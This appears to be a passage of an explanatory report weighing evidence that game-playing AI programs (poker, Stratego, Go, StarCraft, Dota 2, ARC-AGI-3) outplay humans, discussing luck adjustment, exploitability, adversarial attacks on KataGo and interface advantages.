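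Libratus's win rate of 147 milli-big-blinds per hand is much better evidence of a reasoning advantage over people in general. Its opponents specialised in this game and had real money at stake, yet they lost at almost three times the rate a professional hopes to win. Tiredness may account for some of their losses, since each of them played about 1,500 hands a day for 20 days.

Nobody knows whether DeepStack or Libratus was stronger, because they never played each other. Brown and Sandholm note that Libratus beat the earlier top programs and that DeepStack was never shown to. But Brown and Sandholm built Libratus, so they were DeepStack's competitors, and DeepStack's own team found no weakness when it tested how exploitable the program was.

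### Taking luck out of the count

Sturc finished his match against DeepStack 1,545 big blinds ahead, but his result becomes a loss when adjusted with AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool.

Suppose the program and a human have each put 10 big blinds into the pot and turned over their cards with one card to come, and the program wins with 80% of the remaining cards. It gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 big blinds on average, but any single hand will show +10 or −10. Recording 6 either way would remove the luck of the last card. AIVAT does something close to this, using an estimate of what each position is worth, and the estimate doesn't have to be right. Suppose it values the program's position at +8 after a good card and −4 after a bad one, for an average of 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. The good card then counts as luck of 8 − 5.6 = 2.4, and the bad card as −4 − 5.6 = −9.6. Subtracting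 the luck from the actual results leaves +7.6 or −0.4, which still average 6. The luck terms average zero whatever the estimates are, so poor estimates leave more noise in the result but don't bias it.

AIVAT treats the program's own random choices in the same way, because the program's probabilities are on record. The human cannot see the program's cards and would have acted identically whatever they were, so AIVAT can score each hand as an average over all the cards the program might have held. It cannot do the same for the human, because nobody knows the probabilities of her choices.

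*AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, reports that it cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds, so a match needs only a tenth as many hands. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a similar cut of 68% for a small no-limit program playing itself. With DeepStack's more accurate estimates, the cut reached 85%.

The AIVAT adjustment makes DeepStack's result more precise but otherwise changes it little, whereas it turns Pluribus's loss into a win. In actual chips, Pluribus lost 700 big blinds to the professionals over its 10,000 hands. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* nevertheless reported that it won money in these matches. Facebook AI announced that at a dollar a chip Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand, which is the adjusted rate, since 48 mbb of a $100 big blind is $4.80. The adjusted and unadjusted rates are consistent, because they differ by about 1.3 standard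 errors of the unadjusted rate, an ordinary run of bad luck. But the evidence that Pluribus outplayed a table of five professionals depends entirely on AIVAT.

Kim and Sandholm show how the method can go wrong. The method has no rule for choosing the estimates, so someone who chooses them after seeing the hands can reach any conclusion. Using the Pluribus hands, they tuned the estimates to make the results look as steady as possible, and all 14 players, human and machine, came out winning by more than 2,000 mbb/hand, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. With other estimates, they "proved" with overwhelming statistical significance that each player had won, and also that each had lost.

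Setting the estimates before the match avoids this problem. Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that failed to do this, and they say that the Pluribus results were correct. Sandholm helped build Pluribus, so this is not an independent opinion, and outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the program's action probabilities are not public. Using only the published hands, Kim and Sandholm could correct only for the luck of the cards. Their results ranged from −98 to −22 mbb/hand, with standard errors of 75 to 99, which is too imprecise to show whether Pluribus was winning or losing.

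The statistical evidence is also weaker than the headlines suggested. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only for a profit, and got a p-value of 0.028. The two-tailed test that Moravčík and colleagues used for DeepStack would give about 0.055 on the same result, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The match with five copies of Pluribus is somewhat better evidence, and it also avoids a problem with large tables, where one bad player can lose money to everyone else. In the match with five humans, nobody could compute reliable win rates for the individual humans, so Pluribus may have won most of its 48 mbb/hand from one or two of them. When one human plays five copies, the copies as a group can win only from that human. Elias lost 40 mbb/hand with a standard error of 22, and Ferguson lost 25 with a standard error of 20.

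### Programs that study their opponents

Machines that look for an opponent's habits are older than any of these programs. In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon built one at Bell Labs, based on a more complex design by his colleague David Hagelbarger. It played matching pennies, a two-choice relative of rock-paper-scissors. The machine recorded whether the player won or lost and whether she then repeated her choice or switched. If she had reacted the same way the last two times a situation came up, it predicted the same reaction again. Otherwise it guessed at random. If the machine won steadily, it was because people played in patterns, since a random player would have broken even. Anyone who worked out its rule could make it guess wrong.

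Equilibrium play misses most of the profit available from an opponent's mistakes. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how much it misses in Kuhn poker against seven players with fixed flaws, in chips per hand averaged over both seats.

| Flawed player | Equilibrium strategy wins | Best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Folds or checks everything | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Bets every jack, never bets a king | 0.036 | 0.417 |
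| Calls far too often | 0.096 | 0.375 |
| Bets and calls with everything | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| "Maniac": bets every jack and king, calls with every queen | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| "Nit": plays only kings | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| Bets every queen and no other card | 0.166 | 0.217 |
| Average | 0.079 | 0.406 |

The maniac and the nit make only frequency mistakes, which explains the two zeros.

AlphaExploitem is a neural network that reads the record of all its earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against these flawed players, strong versions of itself and a collection of its older versions. Against the seven players in the table it averages about 0.38 chips per hand, close to the most anyone could win. When Murgoci and colleagues hid this record from the network, its average fell to 0.09, about what the equilibrium strategy earns, so nearly all of the extra profit came from what it had worked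 out about each opponent. Against seven players it had not trained with, it won about 0.10 per hand, while the best responses average 0.20.

The researchers found the same pattern in Leduc hold'em, a game with six cards and two betting rounds. AlphaExploitem won 1.10 big blinds per hand from familiar flawed players and 1.16 from new ones, and about half as much with the record hidden. Murgoci and colleagues write that it does this without losing performance against equilibrium opponents, but in their results it came close to breaking even against equilibrium play and didn't quite get there.

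In *StratFormer*, Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) report more trouble. Their program first learns to predict an opponent's actions while playing an equilibrium strategy, then learns to shift toward best responses, shifting furthest against the most exploitable opponents. They tested it in Leduc hold'em against players made by pushing an equilibrium strategy mildly or strongly toward some habit. The table shows how many more big blinds per hand StratFormer won than an equilibrium strategy dealt the same cards.

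| Opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.00 | −0.050 |
| Passive, mild | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Over-caller, mild | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Loose and aggressive, mild | 0.25 | −0.020 |
| Tight and passive, mild | 0.33 | +0.071 |
| Passive, strong | 0.33 | +0.139 |
| Nit, mild | 0.34 | −0.021 |
| Maniac, mild | 0.46 | +0.173 |
| Nit, strong | 0.48 | +0.084 |
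| Over-caller, strong | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Tight and passive, strong | 0.53 | +0.046 |
| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Maniac, strong | 1.26 | +0.821 |

The gain averages 0.106 across the 12 flawed opponents, but almost two-thirds of it comes from the strong maniac. Without that opponent, the average is 0.041. StratFormer did worse than plain equilibrium play against four of the six mildly flawed opponents, although two of those differences are within the margin of error. The largest was against the mild over-caller. Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too much against this opponent, who rarely folds, which would mean that it responded to a real weakness in the wrong way.

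Describing the loss of 0.050 against equilibrium play as near-equilibrium safety seems too generous, because a test against equilibrium play misses mistakes in how often a program chooses each action. AlphaExploitem's test misses them too.

### The price of exploiting

Caen and colleagues also trained versions of StratFormer with stronger or weaker pressure to stay close to equilibrium play. With no pressure, the average gain against flawed players stayed about the same, at 0.102, but the loss against an equilibrium opponent doubled to 0.101. With strong, constant pressure, the program did 0.010 better than the baseline against equilibrium play, but its average gain against flawed players became a loss of 0.042. These versions played only 1,500 hands against each opponent, so the numbers are rough.

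Since the 2000s, researchers have looked for better methods of safe exploitation, which means departing from equilibrium while capping how much one can lose by it. A common tool is the restricted Nash response, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007. The program solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow her predicted strategy with probability p and can otherwise play as she likes. If p is 0, the result is an equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the prediction. For values in between, the program looks for ways to profit from her habits without losing much if she changes them.

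In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) found that this can be a very favorable tradeoff in Leduc hold'em. Against a player who calls far too often, setting p to 0.5 achieved 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of its exploitability. Playing the best response in half of all hands would achieve 50% of the gain, but could carry up to half of the exploitability. The tradeoff in rock-paper-scissors was similarly even.

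In practice, a program has to discover its opponents' habits before it can exploit them. Li and Huang's program starts with equilibrium play and departs from it only when it has statistically firm evidence of a habit. Before using a new strategy, it calculates the most any opponent could win against that strategy, and rejects it if the amount is above a set limit. According to Scientific American, some poker teachers similarly advise people to start close to optimal play and add exploitative moves only after watching their opponents for a while.

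Over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed players, Li and Huang's program ended up winning 0.209 chips per hand more than equilibrium play would, and its exploitability never exceeded 0.150. A program that used the same predictions but mixed in full best responses gained slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04. Both fell far short of the 1.169 available to someone who knew each opponent's strategy from the start. The main obstacle is time. After 800 hands, the program had begun to exploit only one of 12 players whose flaws were spread thinly over many decisions, and after 5,000 it had begun to exploit seven.

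The limit matters most against an opponent that sets a trap. Li and Huang tested one that first showed an obvious weakness, then switched to the best response once the program tried to exploit it. The program lost 1.25 chips per hand without the limit and 0.009 with it. All of these experiments used small games and artificial opponents, so they don't show whether any such program would win more from professionals than an equilibrium strategy does. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing methods of exploiting opponents needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games.

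### What the professionals lost to

In the two-player matches, the players alternated seats, so the value of the game was 0. The programs had no extra information, since both they and their opponents saw only their own cards and the public ones. DeepStack took about 3 seconds per action and its opponents about 15, but acting faster earned no chips. The programs also almost never deliberately departed from equilibrium. That leaves E − W, the opponents' losses against equilibrium play, as the source of the programs' advantage.

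The same reasoning holds only loosely for Pluribus, because equilibrium play guarantees nothing with six players. But Pluribus also had no extra information and did not adapt to its opponents, so its profits too came from making better decisions on average than they did.

Better players in the same field avoided most of the mistakes that DeepStack profited from, so weak opposition explains most of its margin. The specialists who lost to Libratus were about as good as people got at heads-up poker, so the mistakes it profited from were probably common to human players. Libratus's margin of 147 mbb/hand also likely understates how far the specialists were from perfect play, because it leaves out their frequency mistakes. A best response to their habits would probably have won much more.

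## Does the advantage survive strong opponents who look for weaknesses?

A person who plays the same fixed program many times can look for its mistakes and repeat whatever works. Pim Niemeijer had that chance against Ataraxos, a program that plays the board wargame Stratego. He has won four world championships and 15 Dutch championships, and has been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. In 20 games over three weeks, he won one, drew four and lost 15.

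Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, set up the series in Niemeijer's favor. They told him that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, gave him time between games to rest and prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, thought the program was at a large disadvantage because only Niemeijer could adapt. If the 16 decisive games had been fair coin tosses, the program would have done at least this well about once in 3,900 tries. The games were not independent, because Niemeijer kept changing his play, but that should have helped him.

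### How Ataraxos works

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board. The opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. The higher rank usually wins the fight, and whoever captures the enemy Flag wins the game. DeepStack and Libratus kept track of every hand a hold'em opponent might have, but there are only 1,326 of them. Doing the same in Stratego is impossible because a player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

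Ataraxos learned its policy, the probabilities it assigns to its actions, entirely through self-play. One network arranges the pieces, and another assigns each move a probability and predicts who will win. In games with hidden information, two copies that keep adjusting to each other can cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. Sokota and colleagues prevent this by pulling the policy toward random play, strongly at first and then more weakly, while making each training update smaller.

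A separate belief network then learns to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player can see. It trains on games between copies of the finished program, whose records include the pieces' true identities.

During a match, Ataraxos uses the belief network to generate possible arrangements of the enemy pieces. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements, plays on for up to 40 moves using its own policy for both sides, and averages the predicted results. It then shifts its move probabilities somewhat toward the better moves and picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The search takes about 1.26 seconds per move.

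The search has to stay close to Ataraxos's policy to improve its play. Ataraxos has an Elo rating of 2095 without search and 2218 with it. On this scale, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten times as often as it loses. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for straying from the policy, the rating fell to 1733, because the search found moves that exploited quirks of Ataraxos's own play but failed against other opponents.

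This procedure does not model Niemeijer, and Ataraxos saw no pieces that a human in its seat could not have seen. It did have a perfect memory, because its input records whether each piece has ever moved, made a threat or fled from one, all of which a person has to remember. Both players watched those moves, so this counts as better use of the same facts, although keeping good records is a less impressive skill than good judgment.

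Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. Sokota and colleagues estimate $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program. DeepNash's record is a good example of weak opposition. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, but most strong players had left the site, and its opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced, such as Niemeijer. Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 championship. The two programs never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

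Sokota and colleagues also built a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and involves more luck. The belief network was not ready when testing began, so the AI played the first three series using its policy without search.

| Opponent (world rank) | Version | Wins | Losses | Draws | Score, counting draws as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | Policy only | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
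| Sébastien Crot (3) | Policy only | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Policy only | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | With search | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

Niemeijer's first series was close enough that a program only as strong as he was would do as well more than a quarter of the time. By the second series, he had played 50 games against the same method of arranging pieces and a similar style of play. He still did worse than in the first, so whatever he had learned did not make up for the program's search.

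### Generals.io

Generals.io is an online war game in which two players spread armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained in seven days on four graphics processors. The program played on the public two-player ladder for two months in 2026 and came first in all ten weekly standings.

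The program won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Its win rate against people fell as their ratings rose, from 88% against those rated below 80 to 70% against those rated 100 or more. It beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, 189–67, and shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32–18. The second result is weaker evidence, since a program only as good as shimatetsu would score at least that well about 3% of the time.

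The network never changed, so these opponents had plenty of time to look for weaknesses. The program won 12 of the 15 games that Straka and colleagues counted against the two players after the two-month period, some of them more than three months later. But nobody paid these players to find a weakness, the way Sokota and colleagues paid Niemeijer.

Like a human player, the program sees its own cells, the cells next to them, and a public scoreboard of each side's total land and army. It also receives the last 512 values of the opponent's totals, which a person would have to remember. It seems to infer the enemy general's location from this information. In games against itself, after the armies had met but before the general came into view, one component's attention peaked within one 3 × 3 block of the general's block on 79% of turns, compared with 12% for random guessing.

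Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation. A turn lasts half a second, and each side can make at most one move per turn. The program needs about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, while a person takes around a quarter of a second just to react to something on a screen. In the 10,000 ranked ladder games that Straka and colleagues replayed, the two players together made about 1.6 moves per turn, so each moved on roughly four turns in five. The program therefore can't have made many more moves than its opponents, but it could reconsider the whole board before each one, which no person can do in half a second. Measuring how much of its lead depends on this would require a slower version of the game.

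### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king, sometimes with a piece the opponent hadn't seen. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, a program that plays the game on an ordinary desktop computer.

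Obscuro lists every position consistent with what it has seen, usually fewer than a million, and samples a few hundred of them. It builds a tree of possible continuations from this sample and solves it with a version of the regret method that the poker programs use. It then extends the most relevant lines and solves the tree again until time runs out. The chess program Stockfish evaluates the positions at the ends of the lines as if nothing were hidden. To keep the tree small, Obscuro drops a position when its observations imply that the opponent can tell Obscuro has ruled that position out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this shortcut can discard relevant positions, so Obscuro has no guarantee against a perfect opponent.

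Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of varying strength and then beat the top-ranked player 16–4. That match took two days, so he had one night to study the first ten games. Each player had three minutes plus two seconds per move, or about five seconds a move in a game of typical length. That is very little time for a person to work through hidden possibilities, so he might have done better in a slower game, though people rarely play this variant slowly.

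Obscuro doesn't assess its opponent, and Zhang and Sandholm remark that it may do less well against weak players than a program built to exploit them. Playing Black, it occasionally loses on the third move. White advances a pawn and brings out the queen to attack the king from a square that Black cannot see, Black fails to guard against it, and White takes the king. Any beginner who copies those moves will sometimes win. If Black guarded against the queen every time, a strong opponent would exploit that predictable caution. Against a weak opponent, Zhang and Sandholm suggest, the gamble may be a needless risk, because Black could wait for mistakes.

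All three programs scored lower against champions than against ordinary players. Ataraxos's score fell from 95% at the world championship to 85% against Niemeijer, and Obscuro's fell from 97% to 80%. Weak opposition explains the difference, but not the large margins the programs kept against the best players in the world.

### Liar's Poker

The evidence is thinner for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game that was popular on Wall Street in the 1980s. Each player holds a secret string of digits, and players take turns making increasingly high bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands together. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder can let it stand or raise it once more. The bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid is right and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong.

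In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Solly on smaller versions of the game, with three digits from 1 to 3 or five digits from 1 to 5. They tested it against seven people who had played for high stakes on Wall Street, including former Salomon Brothers traders.

| Version | Hands | Hands Solly won | Solly's winnings per 100 hands | Standard error |
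|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three digits, one human | 100 | 48% | −$4 | $10 |
| Five digits, one human | 100 | 55% | +$10 | $10 |
| Three digits, two humans | 100 | 54% | +$17 | $15 |

None of these results differs reliably from breaking even, so they don't establish Dewey and colleagues' claim that Solly is the first AI to defeat elite players at this reduced game. The results do fit the paper's more modest description of Solly as playing at an elite human level. The traders also had little opportunity to find weaknesses in Solly's play, since each played only 20 hands in each one-on-one test.

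Dewey and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat Solly, and it found weaknesses. In the three-digit game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against this program, which made $12 per 100 hands, with a standard error of $3.

### Poker programs that could lose more than a player who always folds

The top three no-limit poker programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition looked closely matched, finishing within 0.024 big blinds per hand of each other. In *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones with a method called local best response (LBR).

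LBR has access to the strategy of the program it attacks. Each time the program acts, LBR updates the probability of every hand the program might hold. It then picks the bet that would earn the most if both players only checked or called from then on.

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, and LBR's hand would win 40% of the time if nobody bet again. Checking is worth 40 chips. LBR calculates that if it bet 100, the program would fold 60% of the time, and LBR would win 30% of the hands in which the program called. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 56 chips, so LBR bets.

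Local best response (LBR), a crude one-step method, won more than 3,180 mbb/hand from each of the four programs, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Even when Lisý and Bowling allowed LBR only to fold or call, it won between about 400 and 1,050 mbb/hand. The programs' main weakness was that they treated similar hands as identical.

A fifth program told every hand apart but considered only two bet sizes. No opponent restricted to those sizes could have won more than 90 mbb/hand from it, but LBR won 2,403 by betting other amounts.

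The results did not match the competition rankings either. Act1 lost the least to LBR, but Slumbot, which lost more, had beaten Act1 in the competition.

LBR can find a weakness but can't rule one out. Restricted to the fifth program's own bet sizes, it lost 536 mbb/hand, even though a true best response would have won 90. So DeepStack could still have a weakness, even though its designers found none with LBR.

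Human players cannot do what LBR does, because they don't know how often their opponent would fold each of the 1,326 possible hands. Professionals beat Claudico, a program of the same general type as those Lisý and Bowling tested, by 91 mbb/hand. If Claudico was about as exploitable as those programs, the professionals won only about 3% of what was possible.

### Adversarial policies in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Nothing is hidden, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise, and a program that loses badly has made mistakes. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, normally beats top professionals.

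In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called an adversarial policy, solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult that copy to predict its replies. It won 97% of games against the 2022 version of KataGo.

The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until the ring can no longer be saved. The adversary otherwise plays terribly, and amateurs beat it easily.

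People can copy the attack. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used it to beat KataGo and another leading program, Leela Zero. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a popular Go server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to start a small fraction of training games from positions that show the attack. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was to train a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual design caused the weakness.

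New adversaries beat all three, as the table shows. "Visits" measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and about 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

| Defending program | Attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
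| Same program | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more attack positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. KataGo learned to beat any particular adversary with fairly little computation, and extra search almost stopped one of the new adversaries. But KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had trained on, not what makes a ring vulnerable, which a novice can learn from a short explanation, so slightly different rings worked again. Training the new adversary that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train its target. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked,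 from May 2024, still lost more than half its games.

The researchers suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against itself may never see certain positions, so training never corrects its misjudgments of them. Training against more varied opponents might help, as might defences that change while an attacker is still learning. The researchers also suggest trying DeepNash's training method, which aims for equilibrium.

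### Average strength and worst-case strength

A match measures a program's average result against the strategies its opponents happen to use, while exploitability depends on the strategy that does best against it. A rock-paper-scissors program that always throws paper could beat a hundred people who lean toward rock, and its average result would not show how badly it would do against someone who always throws scissors.

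KataGo beats an amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so no single scale of strength can describe all three results. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the adversary proves that KataGo was never superhuman. KataGo chooses better moves than professionals in the positions that normally arise between them, but its advantage disappears in a kind of position that professionals had no reason to aim for until somebody showed them the weakness.

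A match is somewhat closer to a worst-case test when the opponent adapts. Niemeijer's 20 games and Mithraaaa's 256 rule out weaknesses that a brilliant player can find and use in that many attempts. They don't rule out weaknesses like those found in Go, where one adversary needed about 500 days of processor time to win most of its games against a program with only modest search. Matches against people therefore don't show whether a trained adversary could beat Ataraxos, Obscuro or the Generals.io program. That uncertainty doesn't apply to a program with a nearly exact equilibrium strategy, like Cepheus in limit hold'em, but researchers can compute such a strategy only for fairly small games.

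How much the gap matters depends on how much access the opponent has to the program. Niemeijer could study Ataraxos only by playing it, whereas the Go researchers could query a copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Keeping a program private makes it harder to search for weaknesses but doesn't fully protect it. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer, a program it had never played before, and the expert who beat Leela Zero used a trick that a machine had learned by playing against KataGo.

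## What happens when the machine's extra sight, speed or material is taken away?

If a program beats people partly because it sees more or acts faster, it should win less often once its designers take that advantage away. The best-known attempt to test this involved AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and neither can see enemy units unless some of their own are nearby. A person's screen also shows only a small part of the map in detail, so players have to keep moving this view, called the camera, and can easily miss what happens elsewhere.

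### AlphaStar with and without a camera

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to none each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program read a list of the visible units directly from the game, so it needed no camera. It could see only what was within range of its own units, but it saw all of that at once.

AlphaStar averaged about 277 actions a minute, compared with MaNa's 390, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. Five days after announcing the results, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's effective actions sometimes came in faster bursts than either professional's. A burst during a battle can matter more than a low average over the whole game.

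DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in the only game they played. When *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) appeared on a StarCraft fan site, one reader objected that the record was 10–0 without a camera and 0–1 with one. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* also stressed that AlphaStar lost once it gave up one of its superhuman advantages. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through its view, reactions or clicking speed. Two agents it had trained in the same way, one with the camera and one without, reached almost the same internal rating.

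One game is very little evidence, since a program that wins 80% of its games still loses one in five. This one had also trained for only a week, and MaNa had the experience of five earlier games. DeepMind's comparison is better designed, because only the interface differed, but it relied on internal ratings instead of games against people, who can attack in two places at once to overload an opponent that has to choose where to look.

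*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a later version that played under anonymous accounts on the game's public server. This version had a camera and a strict action limit, but it also differed in other ways.

| | Matches in December 2018 | Public games in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units at once | Camera |
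| Action limit | Looser | 22 different actions in any five seconds |
| Races played (of three) | One | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |
| Training against other agents | Up to 14 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Players chosen by the server |
| Result | 10 wins, no losses | Ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, one for each race |

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. TLO's rating was about 6,336, so the restricted program ranked slightly below a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0. The camera and the action limit may not explain the whole difference, because TLO did not play his usual race in the 2018 match and the later program had to learn three races and four maps. However, it also trained for three times as long, which should have helped it.

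Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller experiments that changed one thing at a time. Agents that had only imitated human games did worse against the game's built-in opponent when they had to use the camera, so the full view gave them an advantage. Agents that went on to train against each other were weaker under a tighter action limit and, surprisingly, under a looser one too. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with more actions available spent their training refining their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

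According to the AlphaStar paper, there is no universally accepted definition of fairness for real-time matches between humans and computers. TLO, who advised the team and is one of the paper's authors, judged the later conditions "very fair" and noticed that AlphaStar no longer caught everything when he did several things at once. AlphaStar could still select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and its input still listed facts that people have to infer or remember, such as the armour upgrades of visible enemy units.

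### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It received the state of the game as about 16,000 values, updated seven or eight times a second, rather than as an image. A person could find nearly all the same facts, but only by clicking around the map. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than a typical person.

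The rules also suited the program by limiting both sides to the 17 characters it could play, out of the game's 117. Hand-written scripts made some of its decisions, including the order in which it bought items.

Berner and colleagues don't think that reading the game's data significantly biased the comparison with people. The public games can't test this, because OpenAI Five had the same interface in all of them. They were a better test of its strategy, since OpenAI let anyone play against it for four days to find out whether clever opponents could exploit it. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the humans abandoned.

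GamesBeat reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win against OpenAI's Dota 2 bots. Of the 3,193 teams, 29 won a total of 42 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the first winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and that another team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, which means spreading out to attack several parts of the map. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* notes that the bots did not learn during the event.

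*Our New DoTA-Playing Overlords* quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody found the easy exploits that work against hand-programmed bots. But one team used the same plan to beat OpenAI Five ten times, almost a quarter of all the human wins, which suggests that a harder exploit existed. OpenAI Five had the same view of the game and the same reaction time in those losses as in its thousands of wins, so the losses point to a weakness in its strategy.

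### Language models and the software around them

A language model plays a video game through other software, which shows it the state of the game, carries out its moves and determines how much of the earlier play it can still see. In a 2025 run of Pokémon Blue, for instance, the software gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro map information from the game's memory. A human player has to work out from the screen where they can walk, and remember areas that have scrolled out of view. Finishing the game with such help is still evidence of planning, but much weaker evidence of sight and memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing what the software supplied.

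GPT-5.6 Sol has played the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in two setups. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced these turn-based games, which have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI tripled the model's scores by keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it off.

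ARC Prize now reports a score for each of two setups. In the standard setup, the model receives everything it needs to solve the game but carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort.

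| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November 2026, a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

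The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes GPT-6 Astra's top score to the software. The software clearly accounts for the gap between the two setups, but "not the model" goes too far. The adapted setup contains no solutions, only what the model has already seen and worked out. Human players keep their earlier thoughts too, so the setup is an aid to memory, not an information advantage. ARC Prize also has a sound reason to keep the standard setup, which compares all companies' models under the same conditions.

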